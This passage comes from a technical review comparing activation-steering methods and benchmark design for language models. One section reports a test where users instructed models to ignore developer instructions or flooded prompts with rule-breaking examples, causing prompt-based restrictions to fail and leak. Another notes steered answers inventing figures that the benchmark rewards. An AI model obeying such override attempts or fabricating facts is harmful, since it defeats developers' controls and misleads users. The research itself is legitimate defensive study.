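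v = Σᵢ z̄ᵢ⁺ dᵢ − Σⱼ z̄ⱼ⁻ dⱼ

The first sum covers selected features that are more active on examples with the behaviour, and the second covers those more active on the other examples. Each feature's decoder direction d is weighted by its average activation z̄ on the corresponding examples. The result resembles a DiffMean vector rebuilt from selected features, and like DiffMean, the method needs labelled examples.

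Liu and colleagues tested four ways of ranking features on three tasks: resolving conflicts between what the prompt says and what the model has learned, changing sentiment, and reducing toxicity. They found that the highest-ranked features don't always make the best set. In one experiment, they made 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and adding 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets beat the top 100, although the best of 32 attempts will partly reflect luck.

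They propose adding features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked features, and giving less weight to less similar features. The table shows success rates in percent. Each range covers the four ranking methods.

| Model and task | No steering | DiffMean | SAE features | SAE features with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
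| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

Even without neighbours, all four SAE methods beat DiffMean in five of the six rows. DiffMean was slightly ahead in the sixth, knowledge conflicts on Gemma. Adding neighbours improved all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average. More importantly, SAEs can compete on behaviours chosen in advance when they have labelled examples and can use many features. This qualifies the case against SAEs in concept-first tests, at least for broad behaviours like these.

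Liu and colleagues tried sets of 100 to 1,500 features, but a vector built from hundreds of features is much harder to explain than one built from a single labeled feature. Even if it steers well, that is little evidence that any particular label is right.

Comparisons between single SAE features and DiffMean give less consistent results. Xie found that DiffMean was far better at producing JSON, with 98% valid answers compared with 44% for the best SAE feature. It was slightly better at producing lowercase text (96% against 92%) but worse at producing capitals (66% against 82%). The methods were about equal at making the model answer in a given language. For instructions to include particular words, almost the same features were active with and without the instruction, so there was no obvious feature to steer with.

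Xie also tried to get base models to reason through math problems, weakening the steering as each answer went on. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, an SAE feature raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%, while DiffMean reached 13.0%. With Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean scored higher on GSM8K (58.7% to 52.2%), but the SAE feature scored higher on another set, SVAMP (70.8% to 56.0%). Each result comes from a single run, and the rate of weakening that worked best for the SAE differed between the two sets.

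The SAE's advantage over DiffMean also looks less impressive because adding a single word worked about as well. Adding "Since" gave Gemma-2-2B an accuracy of 18.4% on GSM8K, almost the same as the SAE feature. Adding "to" gave Gemma-2-9B 68.3% on SVAMP, compared with 70.8% for the feature.

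## What should a steering method have to beat?

The single word "Since" did about as well as Xie's SAE feature for reasoning, which had looked useful before that comparison. A steering score means little without a simpler method's score on the same test, and each baseline supports a different conclusion.

| Baseline | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| No steering | The edit changed the output as intended |
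| A random or label-shuffled direction of the same length | This direction matters, and not only the size of the push |
| DiffMean | A more complicated method is worth the trouble |
| Prompting | Access to activations gives control that words don't |
| Finetuning on the same data | Editing activations makes better use of the examples than changing weights |

The first baseline is the unsteered model, which experimenters often skip because the result seems obvious. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried to make four models follow formatting rules that the prompt didn't mention. When steered with a constant vector at one layer, Phi-3-mini used the right format in 11.6% of answers and Gemma-2-2B in 10.7%. The unsteered models scored 11.9% and 10.6%, so the vector had no measurable effect. Without those baseline scores, the results could be mistaken for weak steering.

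A random vector controls for the size of the edit, but it may be too easy to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly from thousands of dimensions mostly points where they hardly vary. Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control. The experimenter mixes the texts with and without the concept, splits them at random into two groups, and computes a DiffMean vector from those groups. This vector reflects ordinary differences between texts but, on average, nothing about the concept. Averaging cancels most of the differences, so the experimenter has to rescale the vector to the length of the real one. Repeating the shuffle 20 times would show the range of scores chance can produce. AxBench's results include neither control, so readers can't tell whether PCA's score of 0.105 is better than a random vector would get at the best of 14 strengths.

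### How well do random SAE features do?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar control to SAEs. They trained ordinary SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, alongside three versions that could learn less:

- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder directions throughout, so only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
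- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The soft-frozen version came close to full training in the reported comparisons. It explained 79% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for full training, and scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without disturbing others, it reached 0.78, while full training scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most levels of sparsity. In sparse probing, which here meant predicting a concept such as sentiment from the single best feature, even the frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65.

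The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on the other measures. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because RAVEL averages the intended change with the absence of unintended ones, and such an edit would leave all the other facts intact. Relative to that baseline, random decoder directions provide between a third and a half of the benefit of trained ones.

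Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on all four measures. This holds mostly for the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can still learn a lot while staying near their random starts. Such a direction can take the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random start and u is any useful perpendicular direction learned in training. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to r, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. The near-ties show that a large random component in every direction barely affects these measures, but they don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

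The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. If SAEs trained on real activations also favor common directions, a user who names a rare concept may find no feature for it.

None of these experiments steered generated text, so they don't show what a random dictionary would score on AxBench. A frozen-decoder SAE would be a good control there. The experimenter steers by adding a decoder direction, so any success would have to come from choosing well among tens of thousands of random directions.

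### The dispute over prompting

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, but they accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses. The usual reply is that anyone who can run an instruction-tuned model can prompt it. The developer has already paid for the training, so a steering method has to offer something that prompting doesn't.

Another problem with the objection is that steering vectors depend on instruction-following too. DiffMean and ReFT-r1 learn their concepts from responses that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write. The prompt baseline also has some handicaps, since it starts from only the concept's name and uses one wording, while the trained vectors are learned from labelled examples and their strength is chosen from several options.

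A better argument for steering is that it can do some things a prompt can't, such as vary the amount of a concept smoothly. An experimenter can raise the steering strength by 5%, but in a prompt they can only ask for "a little more". Heyman and Vandeputte used this control to compare steering methods at the same coherence score, 80 out of 100. They had no corresponding score for prompting because it has no strength to adjust. But they didn't prompt for different degrees of a trait in their main experiments, so the results don't show how much finer the control is in practice.

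A user's message can also counteract a developer's prompt, so a developer who wants to keep a model off a subject may prefer a control that users can't override with their own instructions.

### RePS and users who override the prompt

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested this kind of control with a training method called Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It learns one vector for both adding a concept and removing it. Each training example has an instruction x, an ordinary response y and a response yᶜ that includes the concept. With the vector added at a randomly chosen strength, training favours yᶜ over y by raising

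Δ⁺ = (β / |yᶜ|) log P(yᶜ | x) − (1 / |y|) log P(y | x)

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a response's length from deciding the outcome. The weight β is at least 1 and grows as yᶜ becomes less likely without steering. Training then removes the concept direction from the activations,

Φ(h) = h − ReLU(h · w) w / ‖w‖²

and raises the opposite difference, Δ⁻, which favours y over yᶜ. If h is (4, 3) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w is 4.8 and the edit gives (1.12, −0.84), whose dot product with w is zero. The edit leaves tokens with a negative dot product alone. The full objective minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function.

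For a fair comparison, vectors and LoRA got the same examples and the same number of tuning runs. Each was trained with RePS and, separately, with the usual objective, which only makes the concept response more probable. The table shows overall AxBench scores.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
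| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector, usual objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

The vector trained with the usual objective averages 0.650 here over the first four settings, while AxBench's SSV, which it closely resembles, averaged 0.026. The new version varies the steering strength during training, includes a bias term and had much more tuning. RePS then raises the average to 0.720, so the new objective accounts for only about a tenth of the total improvement. The tuned vector also beats ReFT-r1, even though it wasn't jointly trained for detection.

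In four of the six settings, the RePS vector reached 82–83% of the prompting score. The gap with prompting therefore doesn't seem to keep growing with model size, although AxBench's results for ReFT-r1 had suggested it might. The comparison isn't exact, because the two Gemma-3 models had a separate list of 100 concepts and could write longer answers.

To test suppression, Wu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the requests to bring out the concept, steered with negative strengths, and replaced the concept rating with 2 minus its value. Prompting the model to avoid the concept worked better than steering in every setting. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.258 and the RePS vector scored 1.031.

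The ranking changed when users told the model to ignore the developer's instructions. This test used 20 concepts whose presence a program can check, such as a telephone number. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector scored 0.870, while the prompt scored 0.427 when it came before the user's message and 0.171 when it came after. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135, in the same order. The larger model probably follows the developer's instruction better, but it also follows the user's instruction to ignore it.

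In another attack, the user filled the prompt with example answers that broke the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector again did much better than a prompt placed first. It did only about as well as a prompt placed last, but that prompt was prone to leaking the developer's instructions. These results support using a vector when users try to defeat a restriction, but they don't show that it is the best defence, since the researchers didn't test LoRA on suppression.

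### Steering that imitates a prompt

If prompting works so well, a steering method could learn from what a prompt does to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this by running a model twice on the same response, with and without the steering instruction, and subtracting the activations at each token:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

They found that prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. DiffMean steering, by contrast, normally adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), uses the edit

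Φ(hᵢ) = hᵢ + α · ReLU(hᵢ · u + b) · z

where z is the steering vector, and u and b determine how much of it each token receives. If the ReLU term is 0 at one token and 4 at the next, the edit leaves the first alone and adds 4αz to the second.

PSR can train z, u and b to reproduce the prompted activations or, like earlier methods, to make the desired response more probable. When the model under test writes the training responses, the researchers discard incoherent ones and those where the prompt failed, so PSR can outperform the prompt used to produce them.

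The table compares prompting with two edits applied at every layer, PSR and a constant vector. The persona rows show how strongly models displayed evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour when their answers were as coherent as prompted ones. The format rows give the percentage of answers that followed a formatting rule. The steering methods imitate activations in the AxBench and persona rows, and train on response probability in the format rows.

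| Test and model | Prompting | Constant vectors | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.783 | 0.871 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 1.053 | 1.120 |
| Persona, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Persona, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Persona, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Format, Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| Format, Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 36.9 | 68.7 |
| Format, Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
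| Format, Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 50.4 | 71.9 |

By these measures, steering has caught up with prompting on AxBench's layer 20 concepts and on personas. Steering leads on AxBench because its responses include the concept more fully, but on the smaller model they are noticeably less relevant to the request. AxBench also doesn't test whether PSR damages the model's other abilities.

Prompting still does better on format. Five of the twelve types of rule contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, and a single learned edit can't represent every version. With those five types excluded, PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

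Varying the steering amount by token explains only part of PSR's success. On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean scored 0.322 on AxBench with a constant vector at one layer. A constant vector trained to imitate prompted activations scored 0.903 at the same layer, and PSR scored 0.900. DiffMean is therefore a useful baseline but a poor estimate of how well a constant vector can do. Constant vectors at every layer reached 1.053, and varying the amount by token raised this to 1.120.

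These gains make PSR less informative as a test of interpretability. An edit at all 42 layers is weak evidence of where the model represents a concept. PSR also learns from prompted responses, so its success doesn't show that researchers could have found the same control without prompting.

Combining the two seems more useful than choosing one. When the prompt already included the formatting rule, adding single-layer PSR raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini, from 66.8% to 83.2% on Gemma-2-2B, from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B and from 85.7% to 93.1% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral-7B and by less on the others. A better-written prompt might also have achieved some of this gain, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

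### A task where DiffMean beats prompting

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, so each target language gets 2,240 answers. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and an LLM judge rates its relevance and coherence while ignoring the language. If F is the share of answers in the right language and R is the average relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, then

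score = 2FR / (F + R)

The results below are percentages. The SAE version of DiffMean subtracts average SAE feature activations instead of the model's average activations, then uses the SAE's decoder to turn the difference into an edit. The benchmark has no SAE result for Aya because no trained SAEs were available.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: right language | Llama-3.1-8B: relevance | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Aya-Expanse-8B: score |
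|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| English prompt | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| SAE DiffMean | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | not run |

An unsteered model would presumably answer in the language of the question, which is the target language in one case out of 32. That would give it a score of about 6, so the probe's 15.0 on Aya is not far above doing nothing.

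On Llama, DiffMean beat prompting only because it changed the language more often; the prompted answers were slightly more relevant. On Aya, a model built for multilingual use, the English prompt beat DiffMean in 30 of the 32 languages. Even on Llama, the English prompt did better in Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak and Swahili. The benchmark's claim that DiffMean consistently does best therefore depends on the results from Llama, which often failed to switch languages when prompted.

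The prompts were also minimal. For German, the experimenters added "Respond in German" to the question. The same kind of instruction for English produced English 89.1% of the time on Aya but only 3.7% of the time on Llama, about as often as no instruction would. The low rate on Llama suggests that something about the prompt's format didn't suit that model.

Translating the instruction into the target language made a large difference, though not always in the same direction. It lowered Llama's score for Danish from 80.6 to 47.7 and raised the score for Japanese from 48.0 to 72.6. But wording doesn't explain all of DiffMean's lead. Choosing the better of the two prompts for each language after seeing the results would raise the average language score from 64 to 70, while DiffMean averages 82. (These averages are lower than the headline scores because the benchmark averages F and R over languages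 before combining them for Llama.)

A constant vector is probably unusually well suited to steering output language. Almost every token in a German answer should be German, whereas an AxBench answer about coffee stains, steered toward lighthouses, needs to mention them in only one or two places. Examples of a language are also plentiful, and DiffMean used 10 million tokens per language here, compared with 144 short responses per concept in AxBench.

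Language is also easy to detect, but the good detectors steered badly. Linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. A vector from linear discriminant analysis, computed as Σ⁻¹ times the difference between means, scored only 23.6 on Llama. The classifier in the earlier two-number example used the same formula and was also a poor vector to add. *CLaS-Bench* attributes the difference in steering to supervised methods overfitting and calls DiffMean unsupervised, but DiffMean also requires each text to be labelled by language.

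The low SAE score is harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the SAE and ordinary DiffMean used different layers, so the gap in their scores can't be attributed to SAE features alone. SAEs were available for only five of Llama's layers. The benchmark's text reports that the SAE worked best at strength 15, but its list of final settings gives 5, so either the list is wrong or the SAE ran at a third of its best strength.

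### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison should give every method the same labelled data, or show how results change with the amount of data. *CLaS-Bench* used 10 million tokens per language for DiffMean but, because of computing limits, only 500,000 for PCA and 100,000 for linear discriminant analysis. Its results therefore don't show whether DiffMean would still win with equal data. Prompts can also use labelled data, by including some training examples as demonstrations.

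Tuning effort needs the same care, as SSV's rise from 0.026 to 0.650 shows. Giving each method the same number of runs helps, but the search also has to cover settings that suit each one. On the Gemma-2 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues tried the same two learning rates, 0.04 and 0.08, for vectors, LoRA and LoReFT. For Gemma-3, they added lower rates for LoRA and LoReFT to get good performance. They acknowledge that a more exhaustive search might improve the best scores for both methods, so LoRA's low scores on larger models aren't strong evidence against finetuning.

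Experimenters should tune prompts as well as vectors. If they use a set of development requests to choose a vector's strength, they should use the same requests to choose the prompt's wording. Otherwise, they are comparing a tuned vector with a first attempt at a prompt. Their report should give each prompt's exact wording, where it appears, who or what wrote it and how many versions they tried.

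Steering methods require different kinds of resources, so a single total would hide important differences. A prompt needs no training but adds tokens to every request. A vector adds almost no computation per token, but it requires access to the model's activations and new training for each model. LoRA adds no computation during use once its correction is merged into the weights, but merging is impractical for a service that switches between many concepts. The comparison should also include development work. The RePS experiments took about 1,000 tuning runs, and PSR's persona and format experiments needed working prompts, generated responses and judges to filter those responses before training could begin.

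## Which concepts and prompts should be tested and held out?

Even with well-tuned baselines, the ranking of methods depends on which concepts a benchmark includes. DiffMean does almost as well as prompting on some lists of concepts and fails almost completely on others. The ranking also depends on what the experimenters kept out of training, because only some methods can steer towards concepts they weren't trained on.

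### What is on AxBench's list

In November 2024, Wu and colleagues downloaded SAE feature labels from Neuronpedia, at most 16,000 for each SAE. They sampled AxBench's four concept lists, together called CONCEPT500, from these labels. The larger lists for layer 20 of both models form CONCEPT16K. An LLM then sorted the labels by genre. On average, 67% of the concepts in CONCEPT500 are about ordinary text, 25% are about code and 8% are about mathematics.

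Many of the labels are narrow. One is "References to rental services and associated equipment", and others cover C++ syntax and layout attributes in user interfaces. A few, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so vague that almost any text would fit them. None of the paper's ten sample labels describes a personality trait or a way of answering, such as politeness.

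This list helps SAEs, because a concept chosen by a user might have no matching feature. It also makes the task rather artificial for every method. A third of the concepts are about code or mathematics, but the test requests are general ones from AlpacaEval, so a model may have to work variable declarations into advice on looking after a wooden table.

A feature can be narrow even when its label sounds broad. In one example, a model steered with an SAE feature labeled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" was asked to explain natural selection. It called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. The feature seems to represent something closer to event reviews than to positive sentiment.

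### Behaviours at three levels of detail

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, started from behaviours instead of SAE features. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, and describes targets in each domain at three levels of detail. They borrowed the levels from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, how it computes it, and how it is physically implemented. The examples below come from the benchmark.

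| Domain | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Present decisions as one's own choice | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Language features | Redundancy | Paraphrase a point immediately | Include "(i.e.," |

Each combination of domain and level has eight concepts, so there are 72 in total. For each concept, an LLM wrote 70 training questions, five validation questions and 30 test questions. Every question has one answer that shows the concept and one that shows the opposite, with the wording otherwise as similar as possible. The LLM also rewrote the questions so that the questions alone wouldn't prompt the concept, and human annotators checked the data.

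The published scores cover Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An LLM judge rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table averages the published scores over the three domains and three models.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
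| Prompting with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| RePS vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control degrades as the target becomes more detailed. DiffMean, however, scores the same at the first two levels, close to prompting without examples, and then collapses at level 3, where the answer has to contain an exact word or phrase. A likely reason is that DiffMean adds the same vector at every token, while a word like "hooray" needs to appear only once. RePS does better at level 3, probably because it is trained to make whole responses more likely, including the required word.

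The chosen steering strengths also suggest that DiffMean had no good setting at level 3. In 56 of the 72 combinations of concept and model, the search on the validation questions selected a strength of 1, the lowest value in the published settings. This was probably because no strength produced the word and the lowest did the least damage.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean reached 30% of the prompting score on AxBench but 101% at SteerEval's first level. Besides using different concepts, SteerEval uses questions that suit its concepts better, so even the unsteered model scores about 1. SteerEval's matched pairs of answers also give DiffMean cleaner training data. Still, DiffMean's poor result on AxBench doesn't hold for every kind of concept.

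Broad concepts aren't always easy for DiffMean either. Xu and colleagues built a fourth domain on reasoning patterns, such as deducing a conclusion strictly from stated premises. On Gemma, DiffMean scored 2.04 at the first level of this domain, while prompting scored 3.08. (Some of the averages in the paper's text appear to include this domain, so they differ slightly from those in the table above.)

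### Four things an experimenter can hold out

Papers use "held-out" for several different tests, and a method can pass one and fail another.

| New at test time | Question it answers | Methods that can take the test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Does the edit work beyond its training examples? | All |
| Kinds of request | Does it work in situations unlike the training examples? | All |
| Concepts | Can the method steer from a description alone? | Prompting, and networks that turn descriptions into edits |
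| Anything not used in developing the method | Did its designers tune it to the test? | All |

Both benchmarks hold out requests. SteerEval's test questions come from the same process as its training questions, which makes success easier.

AxBench also changes the kind of request somewhat between training and testing. Its training instructions came from Dolly for ordinary text, a set of Python puzzles for code, and GSM8K for mathematics. A vector for C++ syntax was therefore trained on answers to coding tasks, then tested on AlpacaEval's general requests. The published scores don't separate the genres, so it isn't clear how much this change lowers performance. All of the requests are single messages, so the results provide little evidence about long conversations. SteerEval has the same limitation.

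AxBench did less to keep its test data out of development. Wu and colleagues tuned each method's training settings on ten concepts that overlap with CONCEPT500. Ten concepts out of 500 can't change an average much, but the criterion used for tuning may matter more. To save computing time, they chose the settings for the supervised vector methods by how well the vectors detected concepts. Good detectors often steer badly, so this could have lowered some methods' steering scores, and it may partly explain why SSV came last on AxBench.

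Holding out concepts excludes most of the methods in AxBench. Without examples, DiffMean has nothing to subtract, and linear probes, SSV, ReFT-r1 and LoRA have nothing to train on. An experimenter can generate examples for less than a cent, but the test then measures how few examples a method needs to learn a new concept. Wu and colleagues tried this with ReFT-r1, using as few as three examples with the concept and three without. At the earlier layers, its scores rose with more examples and then levelled off.

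An SAE is a borderline case, because one can search its labels for a new concept without any examples. AxBench did not test this search, because it used the SAE's own labels as its concepts.

### Steering from a description

Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to steer toward concepts without examples of them. They trained ReFT-r1 vectors for CONCEPT16K, left out the concepts in CONCEPT500, and finetuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's vector from its description. The predicted vectors detected held-out concepts almost as well as vectors trained on examples did. They steered less well, scoring 0.415 compared with 0.509 on the smaller model and 0.466 compared with 0.630 on the larger one. Both scores were still well above DiffMean's at the same layers, although DiffMean had examples of every concept.

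The network worked better with descriptions in English than in other languages. Given the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*, it produced a vector that mainly promoted words such as "ethical" and "moral". The first two characters of the title mean "morality" in modern Chinese, so the network seems to have used their literal meaning.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear map, with a constant term, between the vectors of the two Gemma models. They left CONCEPT500 out of the fitting, then used the map to transfer vectors for those concepts from one model to the other. The transferred vectors kept most of their steering effect, scoring 0.444 on the smaller model and 0.541 on the larger one. This is only a partial test of held-out concepts, because the original vectors had been trained on examples of the concepts that were new to the map.

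Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces parameters for another network. Here the parameters are a steering vector. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model under test with some of the later layers removed. It reads a description s of the concept and produces a vector Δ, which the experimenters add at layer 20. They trained three versions on up to about 16,000 concepts from AxBench. One sees only the description, one also sees the user's request x, and the best one also reads the model's activations while it processes the request:

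h′ = h + Δ(s, x)

Training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the steered model assigns a high probability to AxBench's example responses. At test time, the hypernetwork needs only the description of a new concept.

FLAS, short for Flow-based Activation Steering, also takes a description, but moves the activation in several steps. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a small network v that looks at the current activations, the time t and the concept c, and decides where to move next. With N steps and a total time T, each step is

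hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

They used three steps and T = 2, so each step adds two-thirds of v. If v is (3, 0) at the first step and (0, 3) at the next two, the activation moves by (2, 0), then by (0, 2) twice, for a total of (2, 4). The path can bend and can differ between tokens. If v were always the same vector for a concept, the result would be ordinary activation addition with strength T.

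The table shows AxBench scores at layer 20 for concepts that each network saw in training and for held-out concepts. Prompting involves no training, so its two scores differ only because the lists of concepts differ.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, held-out | 9B, seen | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
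| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with the model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer averages 0.917 on the AxBench leaderboard, roughly matching prompting, but that score is for concepts it saw in training. On held-out concepts, HyperSteer averages 0.77 and prompting averages 0.93. Prompting did slightly better on the held-out concepts than on the training concepts, so the held-out ones don't seem harder, and HyperSteer's lower score probably reflects the lack of training on them.

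HyperSteer generalises well for a learned method. On the larger model, the version that receives only a concept's description scored 0.633 on held-out concepts, about the same as ReFT-r1 scored with examples of every concept (0.630). Sun and colleagues found that the held-out score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts. They also note that the quality of the SAE labels limits what the hypernetwork can learn.

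### Has FLAS overtaken prompting?

Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. They excluded 500 randomly chosen concepts from training and used 100 of them for the main results. On the smaller model, they later tested all 500 and got a mean score of 1.003 (95% confidence interval 0.984 to 1.022). The larger test is a useful check because they had also compared versions of FLAS on the same 100 concepts. If the two runs are comparable, the other 400 concepts averaged about 1.00, so the main result doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

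The comparison with prompting is less secure. Jin and colleagues took the baseline scores from the AxBench and HyperSteer papers instead of running the baselines on their own concepts. HyperSteer's list of held-out concepts wasn't public, so they had to make another. They also let FLAS write up to 256 tokens, while AxBench stops at 128, and a longer answer has more room for the concept. But FLAS used one fixed strength for every concept, whereas AxBench tunes the strength separately for each.

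Jin and colleagues estimate, based on the smaller model, that the choice of 100 concepts alone can shift a score by about 0.038 in either direction. On that model, FLAS leads prompting by 0.253, far more than the choice of concepts is likely to explain, though the longer answers may have contributed. On the larger model, it leads by only 0.022, which could easily be chance. They also tested FLAS on Qwen3-4B, where it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts, but they compared this score with prompting on Gemma, not Qwen.

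Some answers that earned FLAS points contain invented facts. For the concept "numerical references or identifiers", the experimenters asked why people can't see the stars from a city. The steered model produced an invented figure of 181,000 artificial lights illuminating the night sky and attributed it to a US government agency. The answer scored 1.2, while a prompted answer without such numbers scored 0. AxBench doesn't penalise false statements, so a concept like this rewards a model for making up figures.

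In a control experiment for FLAS, Jin and colleagues removed the part of the network that takes in the concept, so that the edit couldn't depend on it. The score on held-out concepts fell to 0.109, about as low as PCA, the linear probe and LAT scored on AxBench with the same model and layer. The concept lists and answer lengths differ, but scores this low are no evidence that the vectors from those three methods represent their concepts.

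### When a held-out concept isn't really new

CONCEPT16K contains many labels with similar meanings. Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1 vectors for related concepts form clusters, and one cluster includes these labels about errors in code:

- "error messages related to system calls and file operations"
- "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues"
- "error messages and exceptions in code related to server or network operations"
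- "technical terms and parameters related to errors and status in programming contexts"

Suppose an experimenter holds out the label about file or access issues and trains on the other three. A response that mentions a "permission denied" error when opening a file would satisfy both the held-out label and the one about file operations. A hypernetwork could then score well by producing the vector it had learned for file operations, without generalising, a problem called concept leakage.

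Random splits do little to prevent leakage. If 500 of 15,582 concepts are held out at random, a held-out concept's closest relative stays in the training set about 97% of the time. Jin and colleagues chose their held-out concepts this way. On the smaller model, FLAS scored only 0.010 lower on held-out concepts than on seen ones. This could mean that FLAS generalises very well or that the held-out concepts weren't very new. Leakage can't easily explain FLAS's lead over HyperSteer, though, since HyperSteer was trained on much the same labels.

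Leakage can change a benchmark's conclusion, as in this invented example. Out of 100 held-out concepts, 60 have a close relative in training and 40 don't. A hypernetwork averages 1.1 on the first group and 0.7 on the second, so its overall score is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.94. If prompting averages 0.8 on both groups, the hypernetwork scores higher overall, even though it averages lower on the 40 concepts that are new to it.

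To keep close substitutes for the held-out concepts out of the training set, an experimenter can group the labels by meaning and hold out whole groups. Suppose a list has ten labels: five about code errors, three about rental services and two about biographies. Holding out two labels at random would probably leave labels similar to both in training. Holding out both biography labels also tests two concepts, but leaves no close substitute for either in training.

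For thousands of labels, the experimenter can convert each label to a vector with a text-embedding model and group labels whose vectors are close. This will miss some pairs, because two labels can describe the same thing in different words. A more direct check is to use the benchmark's own judge to rate how well the training responses for one concept show a held-out concept. If the responses often score above 0, the two concepts belong in the same group.

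SteerEval's structure allows a stricter test, in which an experimenter trains a hypernetwork on personality and sentiment and then tests it on language features. All three levels of a target should be on the same side of any train-test split, since training on "autonomy" could help with "self-directed choice".

### How much do results vary between prompts?

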